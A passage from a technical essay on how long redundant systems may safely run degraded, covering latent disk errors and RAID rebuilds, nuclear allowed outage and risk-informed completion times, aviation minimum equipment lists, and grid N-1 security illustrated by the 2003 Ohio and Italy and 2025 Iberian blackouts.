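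The factor of 5,000 depends on how common latent defects are, and Elerath assumed about one per disk per year. *Understanding Latent Sector Errors and How to Protect Against Them* (Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, 2010) reports that only 3.45% of disks developed unreadable sectors over 32 months, based on field data that Bairavasundaram and colleagues collected from 1.53 million disks. If defects had arrived independently at Elerath's rate, about 90% of the disks would have developed them.

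One reason for the gap may be that the errors come in bursts. Schroeder and colleagues found that 55% to 85% of disks with at least one error, depending on the disk model, had all of the following year's errors within a single two-week period. So a few disks have many bad sectors while most have none. Scrubbing found more than 60% of the errors before any application tried to read the data.

Pâris and colleagues put the lower field rate into a Markov model and still found that bad sectors shorten a mirrored pair's mean time to data loss by 87% to 98% if the operator scrubs the pair only once a year. Scrubbing monthly instead of yearly makes that time at least four times as long. Bad sectors also remove most of the gain from replacing failed disks quickly, because an unnoticed bad sector lasts for months and a replacement takes days at most.

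Elerath also had records from arrays in service, including about 4,600 with 14 disks each. These arrays could survive two failures, so a latent defect found during a rebuild did no harm, but the system recorded it. There were roughly 18 such events per 1,000 arrays in the first 18 months, about 140 times the 0.13 that the standard formula predicted. The simulation matched the records well if Elerath assumed that scrubbing took 48 hours. This match is only limited support for the simulation, because the true schedule was confidential and the simulated result ranged from 4 to 57 as the assumed time varied from 12 to 168 hours.

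On this evidence, the standard formula is off by a factor of about ten to several thousand for arrays like these, depending on the disks and the scrubbing. An engineer cannot correct for that with a fixed multiplier and has to find out how often latent faults occur and how long they stay hidden.

### Disks that fail close together

The formula also assumes that disks fail independently. In one cluster of about 3,400 disks studied by Schroeder and Gibson, two disks failed within the same hour four times as often as independent failures at a constant rate would predict, and within the same ten hours, about the length of a rebuild, twice as often. Their study covered about 100,000 drives and also found that replacement rates rose steadily with age instead of settling after the first year, according to the summary in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus,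 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026).

This clustering of failures does not prove that one disk's failure harms its neighbours, because ageing, a faulty batch or a hot machine room would produce the same pattern. The two disks could also be anywhere in the cluster, and data are at risk only if both belong to the same array.

Many of the largest bursts of failures start in equipment other than disks. Amer and Long cite a study of Google's clusters in which a large share of storage outages came in correlated bursts, but disk failures were a small part of them. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of a failed network switch at the top of a rack, which makes every storage machine in the rack unavailable. Such a failure usually makes data temporarily unreachable without destroying them. A model would therefore overstate data loss if it treated every outage as a dead disk, and would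 overstate availability if it left out switches and power supplies.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Amer and Long analysed 504,624 hard disks that the backup company Backblaze ran between April 2013 and June 2026. The disks had 31,881 failures in 2.0 million disk-years, about 1.6% a year. The failures include disks that Backblaze removed because it expected them to fail soon.

The average hides large differences between drive models. Among models with at least 500 disk-years of service, the worst failed about 95 times as often as the best, though adjusting for differences between calendar years narrows such gaps considerably. In an array that can survive one failure, the risk of data loss grows with the square of the failure rate, so a 95-fold difference in failure rate becomes about a 9,000-fold difference in risk. In Amer and Long's simulated array, the risk also varied by four orders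 of magnitude depending on the drive model. Buying a more reliable model may therefore reduce the risk more than shortening the rebuild by a few hours.

Failure rates also rise and fall together across whole groups of disks from year to year. Amer and Long forecast ranges that should have contained the yearly number of failures 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 44% of the time when the forecasts ignored this shared variation, and 92% of the time when they allowed for it. The simulated arrays became much riskier when all their disks shared a raised failure rate. Amer and Long caution that the records do not show whether disks within one array depend on each other.

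Despite all this criticism, *D-Rex* (2025), a system for placing data on storage machines of differing reliability, still assumes that each machine has a constant failure rate. This assumption may do little harm when the system is choosing between machines over a short period, as long as each machine has its own measured rate.

Other work tries to avoid the degraded period by acting before the disk fails. *IAPRepair* (2026) describes a method for repairing storage machines that an operator expects to fail soon. Copying data from a machine that still works leaves the redundancy intact, but the operator has to pick the right machine. Given one disk that will fail within a year and one that won't, Amer and Long's best method gave the failing disk the higher risk score 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For failures within 90 days, the figure was 83%. Proactive repair can therefore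 reduce the number of degraded periods, but a system still has to survive unpredicted failures.

Solid-state drives have lower annual failure rates than hard disks, according to Thomasian (2024) in *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance*. But their memory cells survive only a limited number of writes. According to *PS-WL* (2025), the probability of failure rises slowly at first and then accelerates with wear. If an array spreads its writes evenly over identical new drives, they may all reach the stage where this probability rises quickly at about the same time. A constant failure rate taken from their early years would then be least accurate when redundancy matters most. Replacing some drives early, so that their ages differ, should reduce this risk.

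### Whether rebuilding causes second failures

Many engineers believe that the heavy reading during a rebuild makes the surviving disks more likely to fail, though nobody seems to have demonstrated this with field data. If they are right, the third row of the vessel's table would apply to disk arrays.

Elerath sees little in the known causes of disk failure to justify an earlier model's assumption that the second disk has a higher failure rate than the first. Elerath also found divided evidence on whether heavy use wears disks out. Design engineers at five disk manufacturers all said that it does, but a large study had found the link weaker than earlier work suggested. In a Linux mailing list exchange where neither side offered more than experience, one participant called it common sense that the extra load makes another failure more likely. Susi asked for statistical evidence and described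 replacing failed drives in arrays whose other, equally worn drives then ran for years.

Backblaze's records also do not show whether rebuilds cause disks to fail. They have included each disk's location only since July 2023, and a disk that fails during a rebuild might have failed that week anyway. To find out, someone would need to compare the failure rates of many disks during rebuilds with those of similar disks in arrays that were not rebuilding.

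Latent defects probably explain part of the belief that the strain of a rebuild breaks disks. A rebuild reads sectors that may not have been read for months, so it often reveals damage that was already there. To the operator, this looks like a disk that broke under the strain. A gentler, slower rebuild would not prevent this damage, and it would leave the array exposed to a genuine second failure for longer.

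The slowdown users experience during a fast rebuild is better documented. IBM tested an array that could survive two failures and rebuilt faster after the second. During the first rebuild, read times roughly doubled. When a second drive failed about 30 minutes later, the system devoted so many resources to rebuilding that writes took about a second.

An engineer can allow for the unproven effect of the rebuild load by calculating the risk with and without it. In Elerath's array of eight disks, the chance that one of the seven survivors dies during a 12-hour rebuild is about 0.02%, or 0.2% if the load makes them fail ten times as often. Greenan and colleagues assumed a 2.6% chance of hitting an unreadable sector when reading a whole disk, which gives about 17% for seven disks. With monthly scrubbing and the lower rate of bad sectors found in the field data, the chance is still about 0.4%.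 A bad sector destroys far less data than a dead disk, but scrubbing takes little effort, and the operator can do it before anything has failed.

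## Deciding how long a system may run degraded

When one of the heated vessel's channels breaks, the operators can carry on at full output while the crew repairs it, restrict operation (by heating more slowly, for example, or postponing other work), or shut the plant down. An allowed outage time is a rule that limits how long a safeguard may be out of service before the operators have to restrict the system or shut it down. Electricity grid operators have similar limits, measured in minutes, while those for American nuclear plants are usually hours or days.

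### The risk of shutting down

Shutting down a degraded system has its own risks. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the operators depend on cooling equipment that may have sat idle for months. *Nuclear Maintenance* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a November 2014 case at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, where operators shut down both reactors after debris clogged the water intake. A backup pump on Unit 1 started as designed but failed three minutes later. On Unit 2, the main generator failed to trip automatically, and the operators had to trip it by hand.

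For the vessel, the risk of continuing can be compared with the risk of shutting down. As before, the pressure climbs too high once a year and a channel fails on one such occasion in 100. With one channel left, the chance of a burst is about 1 in 36,500 per day. If cooling and reheating the vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, continuing is safer for any repair shorter than about 3.7 days. If the repair is expected to take ten days, the plant should shut down at once, because waiting 3.7 days and then shutting down incurs both risks. NRC staff reviewing a draft of the American rules quoted an earlier answer along these lines, which said that a repair counts as having missed its time limit as soon as the plant expects it to overrun.

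The NRC's *Issue 117* describes a computer system that British engineers built to make this comparison for their gas-cooled reactors. It calculates how likely an accident is with the equipment that is currently unavailable. If the likelihood is above an upper threshold, the operators shut the reactor down quickly, unless the shutdown state is more dangerous than continuing to run. Below a lower threshold they may keep running indefinitely, and between the two they may run for a limited time.

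### Fixed allowed outage times

Every American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set out the equipment the plant needs to run safely. If some of it breaks, the operators must either shut down or follow a stated remedy. In an example from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* of 2018, they have 7 days to restore a broken subsystem. If they miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down within another 6 hours and have it cold within 36.

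Engineers originally set these times by judgement, as an NRC task group acknowledged. Until the repair is complete or the time runs out, the NRC typically waives the design requirement that a reactor's safety systems work despite any single failure. With one of two channels already out, one more failure can disable the whole function.

### Outages that are dangerous together

The limits mainly cover redundant equipment within one system, or systems that do similar jobs. In 1985 an internal NRC memorandum warned that a plant could comply with every limit and still be in a dangerous state, because equipment from quite different systems may protect against the same accident.

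Suppose the vessel has one protection channel and one relief valve, the pressure climbs about once a year, and each device fails 1 time in 100 when needed. The chance of a burst is 1 in 10,000 a year with both devices working and 1 in 100 a year with one out of service. With both out, the vessel bursts the next time the pressure climbs. Two one-day outages on separate days add a risk of about 1 in 18,000. If both fall on the same day, the risk is 1 in 365, about 50 times as high. A rule that allows each device one day out of service permits either schedule.

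The NRC estimated how much safer two plants would be if they never had two such items out for testing or maintenance at once. Its figures add up to about 0.2 fewer core-melt accidents per million years of operation at Oconee 3 and 1.4 fewer at Grand Gulf. These averages are small because the risk models treated double outages as rare, and they are a poor measure of the danger on a day when one occurs. The agency dropped the question as a separate issue because a wider programme already covered it.

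### The Maintenance Rule

In 1991 the NRC issued the Maintenance Rule, which took effect in 1996 and requires plants to monitor how well their equipment performs. Under its original wording, operators "should" consider everything already out of service before starting preventive maintenance. Because the rule used "should", this was advice that the agency could not enforce.

Meanwhile, plants were doing more maintenance with the reactor running, partly because they lose electricity sales every day they are shut down. The median refuelling shutdown fell from about 78 days in 1990 to 52 in 1995. The NRC's *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule* (1997) warned that maintenance with the reactor running could produce brief but significant risk "spikes", even at plants that complied with every regulation.

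Of the 21 sites the inspectors had reported on by then, five had no weaknesses in how they assessed maintenance risk, eleven had some, and the other five had done some work without an assessment. Many sites relied on a chart of equipment combinations that analysts had checked in advance. At Surry, in Virginia, the chart covered only 12 of the 44 most important items. One reactor there had been running for months with a spray valve unavailable and a leaking relief valve blocked off. On five occasions the staff took other equipment out of service without counting those two valves, apparently because they no longer thought of them as an outage.

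During a planned outage at the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio, workers took an emergency diesel generator and several cooling systems out of service together. Analysts had calculated that this combination gave a core damage frequency, meaning the expected rate of significant fuel melting, of 7.7 in 100,000 a year. Workers then took two more systems out for unplanned work, and nobody recalculated the frequency. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, the procedure listed which equipment operators should restore first after an unexpected failure, but it ranked each item as if all the other equipment were working.

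The NRC staff recommended at least changing "should" to "shall", but noted that a plant could then comply by doing a poor assessment. Operators now have to assess and manage the added risk before they take equipment out of service. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute, explains how. Plant staff enter which equipment is out into software that models the plant, and the software recalculates the risk of that configuration. When a planned combination of jobs is too dangerous, planners try to schedule them at different times.

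### Risk-informed completion times

Plants were already calculating this risk, so the industry proposed using the result to set the allowed outage time, which the NRC now calls a completion time. A draft guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, presented this "risk-informed completion time" as a flexible alternative to the fixed one. The fixed time remains in the licence, but a plant with approval may exceed it if the calculated risk is low enough.

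The calculation is short. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2024) gives the formula

added probability of core damage = (F − F₀) × hours / 8,760,

where F is the yearly core damage frequency with the equipment missing, F₀ is the frequency with nothing out for maintenance, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. When the added probability reaches one in a million, the plant has to take measures to reduce the risk. At one in 100,000, time is up. Whatever the calculation shows, the outage may not exceed 30 days.

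If a broken pump raises the frequency from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000 a year, the increase is 4.9 in 10,000. Dividing one in a million by that gives 0.00204 years, so action is due after about 18 hours. The limit is ten times as long, about 7.4 days. The table gives the times for other increases from the same starting point.

| Core damage frequency with equipment missing | Action due after | Calculated limit | Time actually allowed |
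|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 a year | 37 days | 1 year | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 days | 41 days | 30 days |
| 5 in 10,000 | 18 hours | 7.4 days | 7.4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 hours | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |

If something else fails during the repair, the staff have to recalculate the time limit. Three days into the 7.4-day outage, the plant has used about 40% of its allowance. If a second failure then raises the frequency to 2 in 1,000 a year, the remaining time drops from 4.4 days to about 26 hours. The NRC gives the staff up to 12 hours to work out the new limit, nearly half of the time left in this case.

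The measures required once the risk reaches one in a million include briefing the operators on what they may need to do, working on the repair around the clock and postponing other risky jobs. Their benefit is hard to calculate, so NRC inspectors use a rule of thumb when they judge how serious a lapse was. They count one or two kinds of measure as cutting the risk about threefold, and three or more as cutting it tenfold.

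Plants may not use the scheme once a system can no longer do its job, for example because both of its channels are out. The NRC also requires plants to allow for common-cause failure. If plant staff have not established by the end of the fixed time whether the surviving channel has the same fault, they must either raise that channel's failure probability in the calculation or take extra measures to protect it. This is stricter than in 2007, when NRC staff considered the existing duty to check for shared faults sufficient, according to the agency's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007).

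The scheme is now common. By the end of September 2025, the NRC had approved it for 65 reactor units and was reviewing 6 more applications, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

### Instantaneous and cumulative limits

A limit of one in 100,000 on the added probability is cumulative, because it depends on both the level of risk and how long it lasts. Weglian compares it to a tank that gradually fills. An instantaneous limit depends only on the present level of risk. Typical instantaneous thresholds are 2, 10 and 20 times the plant's normal risk, and plants never voluntarily exceed the highest.

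The instantaneous and cumulative limits can conflict. In the pump example the risk is 50 times normal, so the instantaneous limit forbids a planned outage, while the cumulative limit permits one of up to a week. Limits set as multiples of normal risk also penalise safer plants, because a plant that halves its normal risk then reaches the top band at half the former level of risk. Weglian reports that most American utilities are moving to cumulative limits.

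A cumulative limit alone would permit an extremely dangerous state if it were brief enough. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 a year, a plant could run for 53 minutes before using up the allowance. The NRC therefore also keeps an instantaneous limit, under which plants may not voluntarily enter any configuration with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 a year.

Someone also has to decide when the running total of added risk resets to zero. If a plant resets it every Monday and adds 9 in a million each week, it stays under the limit every time but accumulates nearly 5 in 10,000 over the year. To prevent this, the NRC requires plants to show periodically that all their extensions together add less than 1 in 100,000 a year. One outage that ran to its full limit would use up that whole allowance, so a plant can't regularly run outages that long.

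### Zoulis's test of longer outages

If plants use the longer times often, their average risk should rise. *Assessing the Impact of TSTF 505 Initiative 4B Risk-Informed Completion Times*, by Zoulis of the NRC, estimates the increase using the agency's own risk models for nine plants belonging to seven licensees that had adopted the scheme or were about to. Each model includes the share of the year that each piece of equipment is out for testing or maintenance. Zoulis doubled those shares, then multiplied them by five, and finally set every one to 30 days a year, or 8.2%.

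| Plant | Normal outages | Doubled | Fivefold | 30 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee 1, plant 1 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 91.9 |
| Licensee 1, plant 2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 18.0 | 108 |
| Licensee 2 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 28.3 | 50.8 |
| Licensee 3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 35.6 |
| Licensee 4, plant 1 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 31.7 |
| Licensee 4, plant 2 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 70.0 |
| Licensee 5 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 18.0 | 62.1 |
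| Licensee 6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 16.8 |
| Licensee 7 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 28.6 | 63.8 |

Doubling the outages raised the risk of core damage, measured in events per million years of operation, by 12% to 49%. Increasing them fivefold raised it by 49% to 291%, depending on the plant, which suggests that no single rule about outage times would suit every plant equally well.

The 30-day case is meant as an upper bound. No plant would have everything out for a month each year, and the NRC would not allow it. The calculation also leaves out the protective measures plants take during an outage. For licensee 1, it included combinations of outages that the plant's rules forbid, such as pumps from both channels of one system being out together. This may explain the two highest figures.

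In this extreme case, the table shows one plant above the NRC's threshold of 100 for total risk and all nine above the guideline of 10 for an increase in risk. Three also exceed that guideline in the fivefold case. These results do not quite support Zoulis's conclusion that the plants would remain safe and below the NRC's thresholds even in the extreme case. Zoulis does acknowledge that the guidelines are not hard limits and that licensees would find the 30-day results unacceptable for normal operation.

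The study has other limits. The agency's models contain fewer components than the plants' own, and Zoulis calculated only core damage, not large releases of radioactivity. The study also calculates what longer outages would do, but has no data on how long outages became after plants joined the scheme. The doubled case is reassuring if outages grow modestly. The fivefold case is harder to dismiss than it looks, because studies the NRC cited in 1989 suggested that the standard maintenance times in risk models might be too low by as much as a factor of five.

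### The 30-day maximum as a margin for errors

The accuracy of the calculated limit depends on how accurate the model is. If the model leaves out an accident that the missing equipment would have prevented, the equipment looks unimportant and the calculated time is too long. The 30-day maximum restricts the harm from such errors.

In the first row of the earlier table, the model estimates that an outage adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, so the limit would allow a full year. If the true increase is ten times as large, a year's outage would add 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. Stopping after 30 days would keep the added risk to about 8 in a million, within the limit. For this equipment, the 30-day maximum keeps the added risk within the limit even if the model underestimates the increase by a factor of up to 12.

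It gives no protection in the pump example, where the calculated limit of 7.4 days comes first. If the true increase in risk is ten times what the model shows, a repair that takes the full 7.4 days will add ten times the permitted risk, and nothing in the scheme will prevent it. The margin therefore shrinks as the modeled importance of the equipment rises, and the most important equipment has none. One remedy would be to include an allowance for unforeseen failures in the calculation. With the margin ratio of 4 that Benjamin and colleagues loosely derived for reactors, the true risk would be five times the calculated risk, and the pump's limit would fall to a day and a half. That may be too strict for a plant with decades of operating experience, but an engineer could at least calculate the limit both ways and see whether the repair fits within the shorter one.

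The fixed times provide another safeguard against a faulty model. In 2007 the NRC staff said they had considered abolishing them but decided against it, partly because a plant would have nothing to fall back on if someone found a fault in the risk software during an outage. The South Texas Project, the first plant to apply for the scheme, had about 20,000 configurations solved in advance. Its staff had found no fixed time that was too long, though they thought some were too short. This mildly supports the original engineers' judgement, at least at one plant.

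Errors in these models may soon matter more. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants use calculated risk to help decide which changes to their equipment and procedures need NRC approval, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Minimum equipment lists in aviation

Airlines face the same decision before each departure. A minimum equipment list sets out which items may be broken when an aircraft leaves, under what conditions, and how soon the airline must repair them. In the United States the usual repair limits are 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the item. The crew looks up the answer instead of calculating it, so the analysis behind the list has to be right in advance.

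MathPages' *Complete Markov Models and Reliability* shows how such a list can go wrong. Its example is a system of eight components, each either working or broken, which gives 256 possible states, 81 of them total failures. The rest fall into four classes by how long the system may keep operating.

| Class | Repair interval | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 13 |
| Long-time dispatch | 1,600 hours | 78 |
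| Short-time dispatch | 200 hours | 28 |
| No dispatch | 10 hours (before the next flight) | 56 |

One of the states without a limit has components C and G both broken. Either fault alone is harmless enough to leave unrepaired, but with both present, the whole system fails if component E fails. Since nobody has to repair the pair, the system spends nearly 10% of its time in this state. E fails 40 times per million hours, so the system fails at least 4 times per million hours, however quickly the mechanics repair everything else. Putting the pair in the 1,600-hour class removes most of this risk. As at Surry, the danger comes from a combination that nobody assessed, and tightening the other limits barely reduces it.

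The aviation decision is simpler in one way, because refusing to depart is nearly always safe. An aircraft on the ground doesn't need its flight controls, whereas a reactor's fuel needs cooling even when the reactor is shut down. But an aircraft can't stop for a repair after takeoff, which is a reason to be strict before departure.

### Maintenance while the plant is running

Nuclear plants use their allowed outage times to take working safeguards apart for maintenance, as well as to repair broken ones. Weglian credits this practice and the Maintenance Rule with better equipment, fewer unplanned shutdowns and shorter refuelling. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, also counts the practice among the reasons American reactors' output rose from 55% to 60% of their maximum in the mid-1980s to about 90%. But output measures business success and reflects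 safety only indirectly, through fewer breakdowns.

The safety argument for maintenance during operation is that it finds latent faults in standby equipment. Suppose a day's work each year lowers the chance that one of the vessel's channels fails when needed from 1% to 0.5%. The work takes the channel out of service for an extra 0.27% of the time, but the channel is still more likely to be available when needed. However, the crew could get the same improvement by doing the work while the vessel is shut down, without losing the channel during operation. Better reliability therefore justifies the maintenance, but doing it during operation needs a further reason, such as equipment that is needed even more during a shutdown or work that cannot wait for the next one.

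Lochbaum's cases show that maintenance can remove more protection than planned. In January 2015 operators at Wolf Creek, in Kansas, meant to disable one of two emergency cooling systems for maintenance but disabled both by mistake. In May 2014 the Millstone plant in Connecticut had one of its four transmission lines out for scheduled work, and the remaining three could not withstand the loss of one. A fault on a second line took out a third, and the last line disconnected because it could not carry the output of both reactors.

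Lochbaum also objects that the fixed times are the same all year, although the hazards vary by season. On 27 April 2011 a tornado cut the transmission lines to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Seven of its eight emergency diesel generators started and supplied the power it needed. The eighth was out for maintenance, which the plant could have scheduled for a month when tornadoes are rare. Weglian notes that risk software can include the weather. A calculated limit could then be shorter in April than in October. Planners who have only a fixed allowed outage time can still consider the season when they schedule generator maintenance.

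## Restoring the margin after a first failure in electricity grids

Nuclear plants usually have hours or days to restore a lost safeguard. Grid operators may have half an hour or less, because when a transmission line fails, the remaining lines take over its load immediately.

### The N-1 rule

A grid meets the N-1 rule if it can lose any one major element, such as a transmission line or a large generator, without overloading the others or starting a chain of failures. N stands for everything in service at that moment, so the rule applies again after each loss. The rule also covers unforeseen causes, because operators check the effect of losing a line for any reason.

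Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). The city draws 180 MW, so each line carries 60. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each and no customer notices. But if a second line then failed, the last one would have to carry all 180. To meet the N-1 rule again, the operators must bring the total flow on the two remaining lines down to 100 MW. They can start power stations inside the city, and if those can't supply the other 80 MW, they have to disconnect customers.

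In 2003 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), whose rules were then voluntary, allowed at most 30 minutes for this readjustment, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). NERC's planning standards also called for companies to study the loss of one element followed by another, so that operators would have measures ready to use between the two losses. A few areas had to survive two losses at once, for example where one lightning strike could disable a tower carrying two lines. In continental Europe, operators had to restore N-1 security "as soon as possible". The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, the association of the region's grid operators, recommended setting criteria for how long that could take.

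A second line failure can be much more likely than the first, because a line that takes on extra load heats up, stretches and sags, and may then touch a tree. Thirty minutes would look safe if lines failed independently. In a region with 100 important lines that each fail once a year, the chance of another failure within half an hour would then be about 1 in 175.

Computers do most of the checking. They collect measurements from across the grid, and a program called a state estimator turns these into a consistent picture of voltages and flows. Another program then simulates the loss of each major element and checks for overloads and unsafe voltages. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), this second program typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, or after a significant event.

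Operators can also make use of the time a line takes to heat up. If each of the city's lines can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, the three can carry 240 MW and still meet the rule, provided somebody cuts the flow to 200 MW within 15 minutes of a failure. Without that allowance, the limit would be 200 MW from the start. The city gets 20% more power, but its safety now depends on somebody acting in time.

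### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in northern Ohio spread through eight US states and Ontario and affected an estimated 50 million people. FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, did not know for most of the afternoon that its grid was degraded.

Two large generators near Cleveland were already out of service that day, and at 13:31 a third, Eastlake 5, shut down. FirstEnergy did not check what a further loss would do. Investigators later reconstructed the grid as it stood at 15:05 and tested more than 800 single losses. None overloaded a line or pushed a voltage out of range, so the grid still met the N-1 rule.

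The Cleveland-Akron area met the rule with little to spare. Its worst single loss would have been the Perry nuclear plant. Without Perry, demand could have risen by only about 150 MW, or 2%, before the voltage might have collapsed. With Perry running, demand could have risen by 625 MW and the voltage would still have been acceptable. A pass-or-fail test does not show this difference.

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting measurements, but nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped, so the lack of alarms looked normal. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy had no record of it. The operators relied on their outdated information and discounted such reports. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed and were working on them, but for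 over an hour nobody in the control room realised the system was malfunctioning.

The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check. Its state estimator gave a poor result at about 12:15. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule to fix the problem, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Somebody noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because it lacked the correct status of a line in southern Ohio. It was fully back in service at 16:04. The two sets of monitoring tools failed for unrelated reasons, and for much of the afternoon neither warned of the danger.

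At 15:05 the Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and disconnected. Investigators found that, from then on, either of two further losses they tested would have immediately overloaded several lines beyond their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that the line was out, so they did not begin to readjust the system. Two more major lines, Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton, failed within the hour. Smaller lines took over the load and began to fail too. At 16:06 the heavily overloaded Sammis–Star line, which carried power from eastern Ohio, also failed, and the failures spread rapidly to neighbouring areas.

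The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed overgrown trees for the first losses of major lines. The trees were a common cause of failure that threatened several lines at once. Cutting them back would have protected all of these lines, whichever one would otherwise have failed first.

FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to realise the danger by about 15:46, an hour and a half after the alarms failed. By then the only possible remedy was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak that year. Nobody did this, and it might already have been too late.

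FirstEnergy would have needed a plan to respond earlier, but investigators found no procedure for an unexpected loss of Perry, although the company had long known that this was the most serious single loss for the Cleveland area. After Eastlake 5 shut down, FirstEnergy could not have readjusted within 30 minutes of losing Perry unless it could disconnect customers quickly. The grid was still technically secure just before 15:05, and the Task Force concluded that no electrical condition before then caused the blackout. But the grid had already lost margin that it would soon need. The Task Force's simulations showed that with Eastlake 5 running, the loss of Harding–Chamberlin would not have left the grid exposed to those severe overloads.

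### Italy, September 2003

At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, the Mettlen–Lavorgo line in Switzerland, which carried power towards Italy, disconnected after an electric arc to a tree. The neighbouring Sils–Soazza line then carried about 110% of its rated load. Swiss operators knew at once that they had lost the first line, but they did not know how little time they had to respond. UCTE's experts later calculated that Sils–Soazza could carry that load for about 15 minutes before it became too hot and sagged too low.

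The Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, first tried to reconnect the failed line. A protective device blocked the last attempt, at 03:08, because the electrical angle between the two ends of the line was 42 degrees and the device allowed no more than 30. The heavy flow to Italy through the weakened grid had created this angle, so losing the line had made it harder to reconnect.

At 03:11 ETRANS phoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to import 300 MW less. GRTN took ten minutes to make the reduction. At 03:25, 24 minutes after the first failure, Sils–Soazza also disconnected after an arc to a tree. The other lines into Italy overloaded and disconnected about 12 seconds later.

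GRTN could have made a much larger correction by stopping pumps in Italy that were using about 3,500 MW to move water uphill for storage. This would have taken about five minutes. Under the ETRANS checklist for this failure, the operator was supposed to ask for it. If ETRANS had asked during the 03:11 call, the pumps could have stopped at about 03:16, just before the 15 minutes ran out. The 300 MW reduction would have come too late even if it had been large enough.

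ETRANS says it told GRTN about the failed line and the overload during the call, while GRTN says ETRANS asked only for the 300 MW. Neither gave the investigators a recording. After both Swiss lines failed in 2000, the Swiss, Italian and French operators agreed to fax each other information in such an emergency, but ETRANS sent no fax before the blackout.

UCTE concluded that the grid had met the N-1 rule before the first failure, because stopping the pumps would have made it secure again. This reading is generous, because ETRANS and GRTN had no formal agreement about the pumps, ETRANS had only one operator on shift, and the operators did not know about the 15-minute limit. The measure was technically available, but it counted as protection under the rule without evidence that the operators could carry it out in time.

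Italy also had a plan for losing its connections to the rest of Europe, which used automatic devices to disconnect pumps and some customers. In 1993, most of the grid survived a separation after these devices acted. They acted again in 2003, but the voltage in northern Italy had already collapsed during the 12 seconds before the separation. Of 50 large thermal generating units, 21 shut down too early, mainly because of this collapse, and the grid failed two and a half minutes after the separation. The plan covered a shortage of power but depended on the voltage being close to normal.

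### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 involved a different danger, high voltage. A grid's voltage depends on reactive power, the flow of energy into and out of electric and magnetic fields as the current alternates. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and generators or other equipment must absorb it to keep the voltage from rising too high.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by Europe's association of grid operators, describes how this control failed. Power had been swinging back and forth across the European grid that morning. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings, but their measures reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within limits. The swings had also lowered the voltage at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had to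 switch these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, just as the voltage was rising. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but some absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Each generator that disconnected because of high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further for the rest.

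| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The defence plans then disconnected customers automatically, as they should when generation is too low. But customers also absorb reactive power, and lines with less load produce more of it, so the plans could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

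Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency. Wind and solar plants usually provide little of it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept the Spanish grid in step with Europe. The way wind and solar plants controlled voltage was still at fault, but control methods other than the fixed proportion were available.

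### Whether the N-1 rule covered the Iberian blackout

The operators' calculations that morning showed that the grid met the N-1 rule, according to Digital Substation, a trade site. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that the accumulated events "far exceeded" the rule. That is true of the whole sequence, but the first large loss, which followed the failure of one generator's transformer, was only 355 MW. The Perry plant alone could supply 1,255 MW. High voltage caused the later disconnections, so they were not independent, and counting them as separate failures makes the event look less likely than it was.

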